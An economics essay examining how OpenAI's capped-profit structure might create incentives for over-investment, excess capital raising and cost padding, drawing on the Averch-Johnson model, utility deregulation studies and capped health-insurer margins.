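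An investor with a fixed cap wants to be paid early. If Microsoft could earn 10% a year elsewhere, $92 billion paid five years from now would be worth only about $57 billion today. Altman seemed to understand this in February 2021, when he was negotiating a new investment. In an email that GeekWire found in court filings, he told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

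When a cap grows over time, an investor can gain by waiting to be paid. Discounted at the same 10%, $229 billion paid in five years is worth about $142 billion today, $50 billion more than $92 billion paid immediately. Waiting is still risky, since OpenAI has to earn enough to pay the larger sum. But if Microsoft expected to reach its cap anyway, its claim would grow faster during the delay than the money would if invested elsewhere.

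The size of this effect depends on what amount the 20% applies to, which is unpublished. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft $20 billion now and the rest in five years. If the 20% applies only to the unpaid $72 billion, that balance grows to about $179 billion. Microsoft then receives a total of $199 billion, $30 billion less than if it had waited five years for the full amount. If the 20% applies to the whole original target, Microsoft receives $229 billion either way and has no reason to refuse the early payment.

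Microsoft gained from waiting, and it might have been able to delay payouts. Its 2019 agreement let it block them, and a Microsoft executive, Michael Wetter, testified that its approval rights still covered changes to OpenAI's structure in 2025. If it also still had its veto over payouts, it could have forced everyone to wait.

Schizer testified that the yearly cap increases would come out of the residual profit that was supposed to go to the nonprofit. If every cap had grown at the same rate, the $275 billion that OpenAI needed to earn before all further profit went to the nonprofit would have risen to about $684 billion after five increases.

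A growing cap can still become tighter if the company grows faster. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between October 2024 and May 2026, while two 20% increases would have raised Microsoft's cap by only 44%.

### The people who make the decisions

Capped investors' incentives matter only to the extent that those investors can influence the company. Microsoft had, in Wetter's words, "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. Apart from its veto, its influence came largely from the money and computing power that OpenAI still needed. A developer depends most on its investors while it is losing money and raising capital, which is also when those investors are likely to be furthest from their caps.

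Microsoft also had reasons to invest that a cap on its payout could not affect. In an April 2022 email, reported in The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*, Nadella wrote that he feared Microsoft would become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. A company that invests partly to survive will still care about its partner's technology after its profit payments reach the cap.

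OpenAI capped what managers could earn from their profit units, but a large enough cap still leaves them plenty to work for. Greg Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake, by then in ordinary stock, was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In 2017 he wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Anyone who wanted $1 billion would have worked just as hard under a personal cap of several billion. Managers may also want fame, or to be first to build AGI, and a profit cap does not limit either.

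The board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 is the best evidence of who had power at OpenAI. One of the four directors behind it was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. He held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. His vote put those shares at risk, so his financial stake evidently did not decide it.

The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but it could not stop the staff from leaving. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who followed, and estimated that matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion. Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board, and Altman was back within days. The cap limited employees' returns from OpenAI, but not what another company could pay them to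 leave.

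## Over-investment in capital

The best-known prediction about profit caps is that a capped company will use too much capital. Averch and Johnson (1962) derived it for a monopoly whose regulator limits its return on capital, and applied it to the American telephone and telegraph industry. Because such a company's profit grows only with its rate base, the capital on which it is allowed to earn a return, it may buy more capital even where labor or fuel would do the same job for less.

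### Why capital looks cheaper than it is

In the model, a company chooses an amount of capital, K, and an amount of labor, L, which stands for all running costs. Its revenue, R, depends on both. It pays a wage of w for each unit of labor, and its investors require a return of r on each dollar of capital. The regulator allows a return of s, which is higher than r. The company's problem is then:

Maximize R(K, L) − wL − rK, subject to (R(K, L) − wL) ÷ K ≤ s

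When the cap binds, the company earns exactly s on its capital, so its profit beyond the cost of capital is (s − r) × K.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give the cap a weight, λ (lambda), equal to the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar. The weight is zero when the cap has no effect, and between zero and one when it binds. At the company's best choice:

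Extra revenue from one more unit of labor = w

Extra revenue from one more dollar of capital = r − λ(s − r) ÷ (1 − λ)

The capped company hires labor as an unregulated one would, until the last worker brings in no more than the wage, but it keeps investing in capital after the return falls below what investors require. Suppose investors require 7% and the regulator allows 10%. An unregulated company stops investing when another dollar of capital would bring in less than 7 cents a year. The capped company has a reason to continue, because each extra dollar of capital lets it keep 3 cents more profit a year. If λ is 0.5, the formula gives 4%, so the company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar brings in only 4 cents a year. It therefore uses more capital and less labor than the cheapest way of producing the same output.

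The table compares two power plants with the same output, leaving out depreciation and taxes.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $500m | $800m |
| Running costs per year | $60m | $45m |
| Cost of capital at 7% | $35m | $56m |
| True cost per year | $95m | $101m |
| Profit above the cost of capital (3%) | $15m | $24m |
| Customers pay per year | $110m | $125m |

Plant B's true cost is $6 million a year higher than plant A's, but the owners prefer it because it earns them $9 million more in excess profit. Customers pay for both the extra cost and the extra profit, so their bills are $15 million higher.

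Suppose customers would pay up to $125 million a year for this electricity. If the company builds plant A and charges that much, it earns $65 million on $500 million of capital, or 13%, and the regulator cuts its prices until the return falls to 10%. If it builds plant B, the same revenue gives it a return of exactly 10%, so it can keep all of that revenue.

The company could also build plant A and buy $150 million of equipment that does nothing. Its $65 million would then be 10% of $650 million in capital, leaving an excess profit of $19.5 million. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes on the model, calls this gold plating. It is more profitable than building plant A alone but less profitable than building plant B, whose extra capital saves $15 million a year in running costs.

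### Losing money in a second market

Averch and Johnson also concluded that a capped company may gain from entering another regulated market even if it loses money there. The regulator applies the cap to the company as a whole, so capital in the new market raises the profit the company is allowed to earn in the old one.

Suppose the electricity company invests $100 million in a telephone network. The capital costs $7 million a year at the required return, but the network brings in only $5 million after running costs, a loss of $2 million. Because the investment enlarges the rate base, the company may earn another $10 million a year. It gets $5 million from telephone customers and raises electricity prices to collect the other $5 million, which leaves a profit of $3 million after the cost of capital.

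A telephone company with no electricity customers can't do this. Even if its costs were $1 million a year lower, it would lose $1 million a year at the same prices. Averch and Johnson warned that a capped company could use this advantage to drive out lower-cost competitors or discourage them from entering.

### What the prediction requires

For the cap to cause over-investment, the company must have market power, because otherwise a rival could build plant A and undercut it. The cap must also bind. A company that can't reach a 10% return gains nothing from being allowed to earn more, and capital that earns less than 7% lowers its profit. The allowed return must exceed the cost of capital, and the company must be able to choose between capital and other inputs. Finally, there must be no regulatory lag, meaning the regulator adjusts prices immediately.

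When all of this holds, the model shows that a capped company uses more capital relative to labor than the cheapest method of producing its own output would require. It does not show that the company uses relatively more capital, or produces more, than it would without regulation. Many economists believed that Averch and Johnson had proved this too, but *Input Choices and Rate-of-Return Regulation* (Baumol and Klevorick, 1970), a review of the literature that followed the original paper, showed that they were wrong. The company would usually produce a different amount without regulation, and the cheapest mix of inputs can change with the amount.

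They also explained why, paradoxically, lowering the allowed return toward the cost of capital strengthens the temptation to over-invest in the model. Suppose the customers of the company with plant B will still pay $125 million. At an allowed return of 10%, the $80 million left after running costs supports exactly $800 million of capital. If the regulator lowers the allowed return to 8%, the same $80 million supports $1 billion. By adding $200 million of useless equipment, the company makes an excess profit of $10 million, which is less than it made at 10% but more than the $8 million it would make by leaving the plant as it is and accepting lower prices.

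If the allowed return exactly equals the cost of capital, the company earns no excess profit whatever it buys. It then has no reason to over-invest, but according to the lecture notes, it also has no reason to choose the cheapest method.

The model also assumes that the company tries to maximize profit. Baumol and Klevorick examined the proposition that a capped company trying to maximize sales would favor labor instead. A company whose managers care mainly about size may therefore invest too little in capital.

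In 1974, the economist Paul Joskow criticized Averch and Johnson's assumption that the regulator constantly watches the company's return and corrects it. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) explains that Joskow reviewed American regulation from the 1950s to the early 1970s and found that commissions mainly wanted to avoid "conflict and criticism", which came when prices rose. A utility could raise its profit as long as it didn't raise its prices, and formal reviews began mostly when a utility asked to raise them.

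If Joskow was right, over-investment should depend on whether costs are rising or falling. While costs are falling, a utility avoids rate cases and keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong incentive to be efficient. When costs rise, it has to file one rate case after another, and its situation starts to resemble the one in the Averch-Johnson model.

Israilevich and Kowalewski tested this on the seven major electric utilities in Ohio from 1965 to 1982. All seven were private, burned coal and were regulated by the same commission, so differences in technology and regulation couldn't easily distort the comparison. The utilities rarely asked for rate hearings in the late 1960s, when average costs were falling, and asked often after the oil shock of the 1970s. They also produced electricity less efficiently in the later years, as Joskow predicted. But regulation slowed their adoption of better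 technology in both periods, and slowed it less in the later one, which his theory doesn't explain.

### Tests on power plants in the 1970s

Economists took more than a decade to begin testing the theory with data. They mostly studied American power stations, which have detailed records and can use more capital to save fuel, since a more expensive boiler and turbine generate more electricity from the same amount of coal.

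*Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (Courville, 1974) estimated how much more electricity an extra dollar of capital and an extra dollar of fuel would each produce, using data on new steam plants from 1948 to 1966. The two amounts should be equal in a plant built to minimize cost, but the extra dollar of capital produced less than the extra dollar of fuel. Courville reported that the data "strongly confirmed" the Averch–Johnson effect. He left out the plants from 1956 to 1959, which gave very different results, and attributed the difference to a price-fixing conspiracy among equipment makers.

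*Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production* (Spann, 1974) estimated λ directly for regulated electric utilities. The estimate was clearly above zero, so Spann too considered the theory confirmed.

Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) tested the model's paradoxical prediction that costs, and capital's share of them, are higher where regulators allow lower returns. Petersen found both patterns. Boyes studied plants from 1957 to 1964 and found no sign that the cap affected the utilities.

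McKay (1978) reviewed all four studies in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, and rebuilt the data for the first three. McKay's main objection was that the studies were based on a misunderstanding of power stations. A utility needs enough capacity to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year. That capacity is expensive but replaces no fuel, so a large amount of it isn't evidence that the utility swapped fuel for capital. Only spending on fuel efficiency counts as evidence of that. Courville used the total cost of each plant, which combines spending on capacity with spending on fuel efficiency.

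Large plants are naturally more efficient, and in McKay's sample of 39 plants, the cost per unit of capacity explained almost none of the difference in efficiency. McKay's first attempt to reproduce Courville's result was inconclusive. McKay matched the published numbers only after selecting each plant's best year of operation.

McKay objects to Spann's analysis because property and corporate income taxes make capital more expensive for a utility, which pushes it toward using too little. A cap that pushes the other way may only cancel this out, so a λ above zero doesn't prove that a utility has too much capital. When McKay allowed for taxes, Spann's data were consistent with no distortion.

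Petersen's result may reflect where the plants were rather than how they were regulated. Of the nine plants in his sample in states without a statewide commission, seven were in Texas, and all seven burned only natural gas. In the other states, only four of 46 plants did. Gas plants cost less to build and run than plants that can burn coal, so fuel alone could explain why the plants without statewide regulation looked cheaper. The difference in fuel seems to come from the local supply of gas, not from regulation pushing utilities toward coal, which needs more equipment. Louisiana had both regulation and plenty of gas, and its utilities overwhelmingly chose gas too.

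McKay then ran a narrower test of whether utilities had paid for more fuel efficiency than the price of fuel justified. They had not, and some results suggested they had paid for too little. The test did not rule out other kinds of over-investment, such as retiring old plants too early or building a plant where a power line would have been cheaper. McKay doubted that anyone could settle the question with the data available.

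A different kind of evidence, from the lecture notes, is that American utilities made very little use of peak pricing, which charges more in the busiest hours. Peak pricing would have reduced the capacity they needed, and with it their rate base. This fits the theory, but a utility might also avoid peak pricing because customers dislike it or because it needs more complicated meters.

### Forty years of rate cases

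Dunkle Werner and Jarvis have since produced much better evidence. Earlier studies compared plants or states at one time, often in small samples. Their database covers more than 3,500 American rate cases from 1980 to 2022, so they can compare a utility with itself as its allowed return changes.

The effect occurs only if the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital. The main estimate of that gap uses the capital asset pricing model, which calculates the cost of equity by adding a premium for risk to the return on a safe investment. The premium depends on how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. Under the central assumptions, allowed returns on equity have generally been 2 to 5 percentage points too high since 1998. Under assumptions more favorable to the utilities, the gap is 0.5 to 2 points. American regulators have also allowed up to 4 points more than British ones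 over the past three decades, although nobody can be sure that the British figure is right.

Ordinary financial explanations don't seem to account for this. According to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, a 2019 study by Rode and Fischbeck ruled out changes in utilities' debt, in the risk of their shares and in the premium investors demand for holding stocks in general. Rode and Fischbeck suggested that commissions are reluctant to approve a return below 10%. The average for electric utilities has since fallen slightly below 10%.

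Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found signs of similar habits among utility commissions. Commissions tend to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can cost customers millions of dollars. They also approve returns about 0.3 percentage points lower when a case goes to a decision than when the parties settle.

The strategic timing of rate cases adds to the gap. The gap is about 0.14 points wider for each additional year between cases, although causation could run both ways, since a utility earning a generous return has reason to delay its next case.

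Dunkle Werner and Jarvis measured over-investment by comparing changes in a utility's capital from one rate case to the next with changes in the gap between its allowed return and the interest rate on government bonds. They removed the effects of events that affected all utilities at the same time, such as recessions. In the published paper, they report that each additional percentage point of return is associated with 2% to 4% more capital. In a March 2025 draft, they had estimated 3% to 4%.

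The draft's details mostly fit the theory. Capital rose while total running costs showed no clear increase, and the clearest growth was in local distribution networks, whose capital is most likely to earn the regulated return. But the researchers caution that causation may run the other way, because a commission that wants more investment, perhaps to create jobs, may raise the allowed return to pay for it.

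These results also don't fully match the original model. In that model, a lower allowed return leads to more capital, which Petersen claimed to find, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that a higher return does. The most likely reason is that real utilities can't buy as much equipment as they like. They have to propose projects and defend them before a commission, and a higher return makes it worth proposing more projects and defending them harder. There is good evidence that utilities respond to a generous return by acquiring capital, but only weak evidence that lowering the return makes them acquire more.

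The effect is also fairly small. If a utility has a $10 billion rate base, half of it equity, one more point of return on equity costs its customers $50 million a year even if the utility builds nothing. If it also adds 3% to its capital, customers pay about another $22 million a year in returns, before depreciation, and they get some use out of the new equipment. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis likewise attribute most of their estimated $7 billion a year in excess costs to the high returns themselves, and call over-investment a "largely second order effect" for consumers. They add that other problems, such as slow permits, discourage utilities from building, so an incentive to over-invest doesn't prove that the country has too many power lines.

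### Chips and salaries

An AI developer can also substitute capital for labor by buying more chips instead of paying engineers to make its software run on fewer. A utility-style cap could badly distort that choice.

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion of chips that last five years, a cost of capital of 15% and an allowed return of 20%. For $400 million a year, its engineers could make the software efficient enough to run on half the chips. That would save $1 billion a year in depreciation and $750 million in the cost of capital, so after paying for the engineering, the developer's true costs would fall by $1.35 billion a year. But its rate base would shrink by $5 billion, which would reduce its excess profit by $250 million a year. If the developer could pass all its costs on to customers, its owners would be better off keeping all the chips.

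OpenAI's cap depended on how much money investors put in, not on whether OpenAI spent it on chips or researchers. The cap therefore did not create the Averch–Johnson bias toward capital over labor, even though an AI developer has plenty of room to substitute one for the other.

Market power works differently too. A utility's customers pay for plant B because the commission builds its cost into their rates. OpenAI had rivals, and buying unnecessary chips wouldn't have made its customers willing to pay more. The cost would have come out of profit. Investors below their caps would have lost part of their own return, so they had good reason to object. For investors certain to reach their caps, the nonprofit would have borne the cost. (Such investors have little reason to object to waste of any kind, including in salaries.)

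The company also faced no rate case in which a regulator could take back its savings. A utility has more reason to cut costs just after a rate case than just before the next one, a cycle that a lifetime cap doesn't create.

### Raising too much money

A lifetime cap may create a different temptation, to raise too much money on capped terms, because the maximum payout grows with the amount investors put in.

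Suppose a developer will make $500 billion over its lifetime, before repaying whoever funds its next data center. Its existing investors can receive at most $100 billion, and everything above the caps goes to a nonprofit. The developer can raise the $10 billion cost of the data center by borrowing for ten years at 8% or by selling new stakes with returns capped at seven times the investment.

| | Existing investors | Lenders or new investors | Nonprofit |
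|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year loan | $100bn | $21.6bn | $378.4bn |
| New capped stakes | $100bn | $70bn | $330bn |

The data center is the same in both cases, but selling stakes costs the nonprofit about $48 billion more. This mainly moves money from the nonprofit to the new investors. It wastes equipment only if the ease of raising money also leads the developer to build things it doesn't need.

A utility's existing shareholders want a larger rate base because they collect the extra profit. The developer's existing investors gain nothing from the new stakes and could end up with less. If the developer made only $120 billion and divided it in proportion to the caps, they would receive about $71 billion if it had sold new stakes, compared with $98 billion if it had taken the loan.

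The position changes if an existing investor supplies the new money. For example, an investor who put in $10 billion with a cap of seven times would receive $70 billion if their share of the profit would be worth $100 billion without the cap. If the developer accepts another $4.3 billion from this investor on the same terms, the cap rises to about $100 billion. The investor gains roughly $30 billion for $4.3 billion, even if the developer has no use for the money. This is the closest equivalent to adding useless equipment to a rate base.

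Microsoft was the OpenAI investor best placed to over-invest in this way, because it invested repeatedly. But the temptation shrinks if each new round has a lower multiple than the last, as OpenAI's early rounds did.

The temptation to over-invest also disappears if the cap gives investors no more than they need. If OpenAI would pay Microsoft either the full 7.1 times its investment after ten years or nothing, Microsoft would need at least a 57% chance of success to average a return of 15% a year. Below that, even the full cap is too small a reward for the risk. Above it, each additional dollar invested is worth more than it costs, as each dollar added to the rate base is for a utility with a generous allowed return.

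The second-market result carries over similarly. Suppose a developer raises $5 billion on capped terms for a new business that returns only $4 billion. If returns are capped at seven times the investment, the new investors can still collect up to $35 billion from the profits of the developer's main product. They would care much less about the new business than about the company's total profit. A cap that applied only to profits from the new business would remove the incentive to fund one that loses money.

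Managers who want to build AGI first might also gain, since more money buys more chips. They resemble the company that maximizes its size, and the original model's prediction about capital fails for that kind of company.

The nonprofit stood to lose from every unnecessary sale of capped stakes, and it had much more power to prevent these sales than a utility's customers have to prevent over-investment. A board that wanted the largest surplus would have raised as little as it could and pushed for low multiples. But the board might reasonably have given up some of the surplus to get more computing power sooner for the sake of its mission.

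OpenAI appears to have needed the money it raised. Before Microsoft's largest investment, its losses far exceeded its revenue, so it couldn't have paid for its computers from its own earnings, and a lender would have had little reason to lend it $10 billion.

OpenAI's heavy spending on computers is not evidence of over-investment either. Anthropic, which has no cap on investors' returns, also spends enormously on computing, as its November 2026 securities filing shows. Comparing OpenAI before and after it dropped its caps wouldn't show whether they caused over-investment, because demand for AI and the supply of chips were changing at the same time. Petersen's comparison of power plants had a similar problem, since the plants differed in fuel as well as regulation. Better evidence would be a developer that sold capped stakes, especially to investors already close to their caps, when it could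 have borrowed the same money more cheaply.

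## Cost padding

Cost padding is when a capped company spends more than it needs to because its owners do not bear the expense. Examples include overpriced fuel, idle staff and lavish offices. A company can pad its costs without being biased toward capital spending.

### How padding differs from over-investment

The company Averch and Johnson described has high costs because it uses too much capital and too little labor, but it still produces as much as it can with that mix. Plant B in the earlier example had $800 million of equipment and running costs of $45 million a year, and its owners did not want those running costs to be any higher.

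A company that pads its costs might build the cheaper plant A and run it badly. Suppose its running costs rise from $60 million to $66 million a year because nobody bargains hard with the fuel supplier. Its electricity then costs $101 million a year to produce, the same as plant B's. Building plant B raised the owners' excess profit from $15 million to $24 million. Running plant A badly leaves it at $15 million, because the regulator adds the extra $6 million to customers' bills. Since padding doesn't make the owners richer, as over-investment does, something else has to explain why it happens.

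One explanation is that saving money takes work. Another is that someone inside the company usually enjoys the spending.

### The effort to save

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built the standard model of the first explanation in the 1980s. A company's cost is:

c = β − e

Here β is what the cost would be if nobody tried to reduce it, and e is the amount that managers save through effort. The regulator sees c but not β or e, so it can't tell a lazy company from an unlucky one. Effort has a cost of its own, and each further dollar of savings takes more work than the last. If the company keeps a share b of whatever it saves, its managers keep working until:

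Cost of the effort to save one more dollar = b

Suppose saving e million dollars takes effort worth (e² ÷ 200) million dollars. Saving one more dollar then takes effort worth e ÷ 100 dollars, so managers who keep all the savings stop once they have saved $100 million.

| Share of savings kept | Amount saved | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| 50% | $50m | $12.5m | $37.5m |
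| 18% | $18m | $1.6m | $16.4m |
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Halving the share halves the savings but reduces the net gain by only a quarter, because managers first give up the savings that take the most work.

Regulatory lag, the delay before a regulator resets prices, largely determines how much of a cost saving a utility keeps. A permanent saving of $10 million a year is worth about $143 million in present value at a 7% discount rate. A utility that finds the saving three years before the next reset keeps about $26 million, or 18%. If the next reset is only a year away, it keeps less than 7%.

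Even without any lag, a company can keep some of what it saves. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala 2014) shows that under a binding cap this share is 1 − λ, where λ is the same weight that measured the pull toward capital in the Averch–Johnson model. If Plant B's managers cut running costs by $1 million and customers still pay $125 million a year, the company has $81 million left after running costs, enough for a 10% return on $810 million. To gain from the saving, it has to add $10 million of equipment it doesn't need, which raises its excess profit by $300,000, or 30 cents for each dollar saved.

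A regulator who knew β could solve the problem by refusing to reimburse anything above the efficient cost. The trouble comes when companies' circumstances differ so much that a bill which would be wasteful for one is unavoidable for another. The model therefore predicts the most padding on purchases that outsiders find hard to check. (Contracts that let a company keep part of its savings are the usual remedy.)

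### Taking the gain in other forms

Managers may also spend money because they like what it buys. Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, argued that a monopolist whose profit the law limits will take more of its gain in forms other than money. A $1 million office improvement costs an ordinary owner $1 million in profit, but it costs nothing to an owner who would otherwise have to return that money to customers. The same applies to short hours, pleasant colleagues and job security. It also applies to prejudice, since an employer in this position loses little by turning away the best applicant.

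The economist Oliver Williamson developed a related idea in the early 1960s, which he called "expense preference". Managers of large companies value certain expenses for their own sake, especially bigger staffs and perks, and spend more on them than profit alone would justify. Shareholders normally try to stop this, but they have less reason to when a binding cap limits profit.

Some of the money may go to ordinary workers. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, whose study of power plants is discussed below, cite earlier research suggesting that utilities bargain less hard over wages when they can easily pass on the cost. They also note that regulatory reform led to large wage cuts in some industries, including trucking. Customers pay for higher wages, but this isn't necessarily a waste of resources, because the money goes to the workers.

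### Power plants after deregulation

The best evidence on cost padding by utilities comes from deregulation. In the late 1990s, nearly half of US states passed laws to open their electricity markets to competition. Many utilities had to sell their power plants or move them into unregulated companies, which sold electricity in wholesale markets. The new owners kept whatever they saved, while plants in other states stayed under the old rules.

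Cicala used this split to study what plants paid for coal. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, many commissions had let utilities pass fuel costs on to customers automatically, so a utility gained almost nothing by finding cheaper coal. Using monthly data from 1990 to 2009, Cicala compared 87 deregulated plants with regulated plants within 200 miles that had burned the same type of coal. Deregulation lowered the price the deregulated plants paid for coal by about 12%, or roughly $1 billion a year.

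Plants that burned natural gas showed no such change, although many of the same utilities had owned them. Gas is a uniform product with a public market price, so a commission could easily check whether a utility had overpaid for it. Coal purchases are harder to check because utilities make most of them through confidential contracts and have to match the coal to their boilers. This difference fits the model's prediction about purchases that are hard to check.

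Part of the saving was more than a transfer from mines to power companies, because the deregulated plants switched to mines that needed about 25% less labor to extract the coal. Lazy bargaining was one reason for the earlier high prices, and regulators' protection of local mines seems to have been another. Deregulated plants that had bought coal from their own state increased their purchases from other states by about 25%.

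In a comment on the study, Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) dispute the 12% figure. Using statistical methods that give less weight to extreme cases, they found a reduction of only 3% to 5%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The difference came from seven plants, all owned by Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. The company had started out paying several times as much for coal as other plants did. It renegotiated a contract in 1992, years before the state's first hearing on deregulation, and about two-thirds of its price reduction came before it gave up the plants.

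Cicala (2021) replied that Commonwealth Edison's plants had been locked into expensive long-term contracts and got market prices only after deregulation, so leaving them out would remove the plants with the most to gain. Cicala also found that both coal and gas plants cut the price they paid for fuel by roughly as much as they had been overpaying relative to their neighbors.

The two sides disagree about why Commonwealth Edison's costs fell, but both sets of results imply that a few plants with very high costs largely determine the average. The evidence that a typical regulated plant overpaid for coal is weak. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators' monitoring and earlier incentive schemes may already have kept most plants' fuel costs down.

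*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) examines how much labor, fuel and other spending large power plants needed to produce a given amount of electricity between 1981 and 1999. This is a more direct test for padding because it measures how much a plant uses, not just what it pays. Private plants in states that deregulated cut their staff by about 3% and their running costs other than fuel by about 5%, compared with private plants elsewhere. Compared with plants owned by governments and cooperatives, the reductions were about 6% and 12%. These larger figures are less certain because the two groups' costs had already begun to diverge in the late 1980s.

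Almost all of the savings came from plants that had used unusually large amounts of labor and other inputs. These plants cut both by 10% to 12%, while leaner plants barely changed. Fuel efficiency did not measurably improve, though the data may have been too coarse to show a small gain.

Fabrizio and colleagues measured the savings from the first formal hearings, which on average came more than two years before a state passed its law. Utilities were preparing for competition, and many states had frozen electricity prices in the meantime, which let utilities there keep what they saved. Keeping more of the savings and facing the threat of rivals both gave managers a reason to cut costs, and the study can't separate the two effects.

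Nuclear plants improved the most. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that reactors sold to independent companies produced about 10% more electricity, mainly because their outages became shorter. The extra output was worth $2.5 billion a year. When a regulated utility's reactor was idle, the utility ran a more expensive plant instead and customers paid the difference. After the sale, the new owners lost about $120,000 in profit for every hour a typical two-reactor plant was out of service, according to figures in a 2011 draft of the study.

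According to the draft, commissions could have refused to reimburse utilities for long outages but rarely did. Because every reactor has its own problems, a commission couldn't easily tell bad luck from bad management. It also didn't want to appear to push a utility to restart an unsafe reactor. The draft found no increase in emergency shutdowns after the sales, although these are a poor measure of safety. Some of the improvement may have come from more experienced owners, but companies that ran many reactors did only slightly better than those with few.

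### Health insurers with capped margins

American health insurers are the opposite case, because the government imposed a cap on them. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical care for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for large employers. This limits the margin left for administration and profit. An insurer that collects $100 from individuals and spends $79 on their care has to return $1 to its customers.

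An insurer that spends less than the required 80% of premiums on care has no financial reason to save on care. If it negotiates a hospital's bill down by $1, it pays for the negotiation and then has to give the dollar back to customers. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that insurers responded by spending more. The further an insurer had been below the required share, the more its medical costs rose, nearly one-for-one in percentage terms.

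In a 2018 draft of the study, Cicala and colleagues divided insurers by whether the average share of premiums they spent on care over the five years to 2010 was below the rule's minimum, and compared the two groups from 2005 to 2013. In the market for individual policies, insurers that had been below the minimum spent about 7% more on care per customer than they would have without the rule. The effect grew from about 5% in 2011 to 11% in 2013. Premiums showed no lasting change. In the market for employers' policies, spending rose by about 2%, but that estimate is imprecise.

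The margin rule is the most likely cause of the increase, given the sudden break in 2011. Insurers could have met the rule by relabeling office expenses as medical ones, but administrative costs changed too little to explain the increase. Other parts of the health care law took effect at about the same time, however, and may have affected the two groups differently.

Customers got something for the money in some cases. The insurers may have covered more treatment or paid hospitals more for the same treatment, and the data don't show how much of each they did. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had in all likelihood lowered patients' own payments. The study therefore shows that capped insurers stopped holding down costs, but not that they wasted all of the money.

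### When padding would begin at an AI developer

The power plant studies are an imperfect guide to OpenAI. Deregulated plants began to keep their savings, but they also lost the guarantee that customers would cover their costs and had to compete. OpenAI always had competitors and never had such a guarantee.

The insurers are a closer match for capped-return developers. They had to attract customers both before and after 2011, and the new rule made them either spend the money above a limit or hand it over to policyholders. A developer whose investors have reached their caps has the same choice, except that the excess would go to a nonprofit. The developer's incentive to pad costs is weaker, though, because a margin cap lets an insurer earn more by passing higher costs on to customers, and a lifetime cap doesn't.

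Who pays for waste at a capped developer depends on how much profit it will make. The next table shows who loses when OpenAI wastes a dollar, under the terms that Kahn reported in 2023.

| Profit OpenAI distributes over its lifetime | Loss to investors and employees | Loss to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $17bn to $205bn | 98 cents | 2 cents |
| $205bn to $323bn | 49 cents | 51 cents |
| More than $323bn | Nothing | $1 |

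In the effort model, the middle column is the share of savings that the capped group keeps. If investors see a 40% chance of ending up in the first row and a 60% chance of ending up in the last, they expect to keep about 39 cents of each dollar saved. They would object much less to waste than ordinary shareholders would, even if the company hadn't yet paid them anything.

Padding should therefore begin when investors start to expect the cap to bind, and get worse as they become more certain. A developer that is still losing money has probably not reached that point. It has to keep raising money, and waste means it must do so sooner and may have to sell stakes on worse terms. Existing investors bear part of that cost, however large their eventual payout might be.

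A cap that rises by 20% a year delays cost padding, because investors who are further from their maximum return have more reason to care about costs. The nonprofit benefits from closer supervision of spending but gives up a much larger share of the profit.

Once the caps bind, a little padding can take a large part of the nonprofit's surplus. Suppose a developer on OpenAI's 2023 terms earns $3 trillion in revenue over its lifetime and spends $2 trillion. The nonprofit would receive about $740 billion of the $1 trillion profit. If padding raises costs by 5%, which is within the range the power plant studies found, profit falls by $100 billion. Investors and employees still receive their full $259 billion or so, and the nonprofit loses about 14% of its surplus.

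### Pay, computing and growth

Pay is the most obvious way to spend the surplus. OpenAI's cap covered employees' profit units but not their salaries. An employee whose units had reached their cap would still gain from any bonus, but not from further company profit. Shareholders normally resist higher pay because it reduces their profit, but investors who were certain of their maximum payout would lose nothing by allowing it.

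The sign of padding would be paying researchers well above what it took to keep them. High pay alone wouldn't prove padding, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

A developer might also buy more computing power than its work justifies. This differs from the over-investment in the previous section, where investors put in more money in order to raise their caps. Here the company would spend its own profit on chips because its researchers enjoy large experiments or want to be first to build AGI. For them, computing power could be what a large staff was for Williamson's managers. (Paying too much to a supplier that also owns part of the company is a different problem, because that investor does gain.)

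Growth is the third likely use. Managers who want the largest possible company could hire more people, enter new markets or sell products below cost. Users would benefit from the low prices, much as some patients probably benefited from their insurers' higher spending. The public would then get part of the surplus as cheaper AI instead of through the nonprofit, but the managers, not the board, would have chosen who received it.

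### What could prevent it

Competition limits waste, especially when profits are low. In a wholesale electricity market, a plant with high costs runs less often and earns less. An AI developer with high costs would likewise have to charge more or spend less on its next model. But a developer that expects to earn more than $323 billion probably has a large advantage over its rivals and can afford some waste. If that advantage might not last, its managers would still want to spend heavily on researchers and computers to stay ahead, so competition would do more to prevent idle staff and lavish offices than to prevent excessive spending on research or growth.

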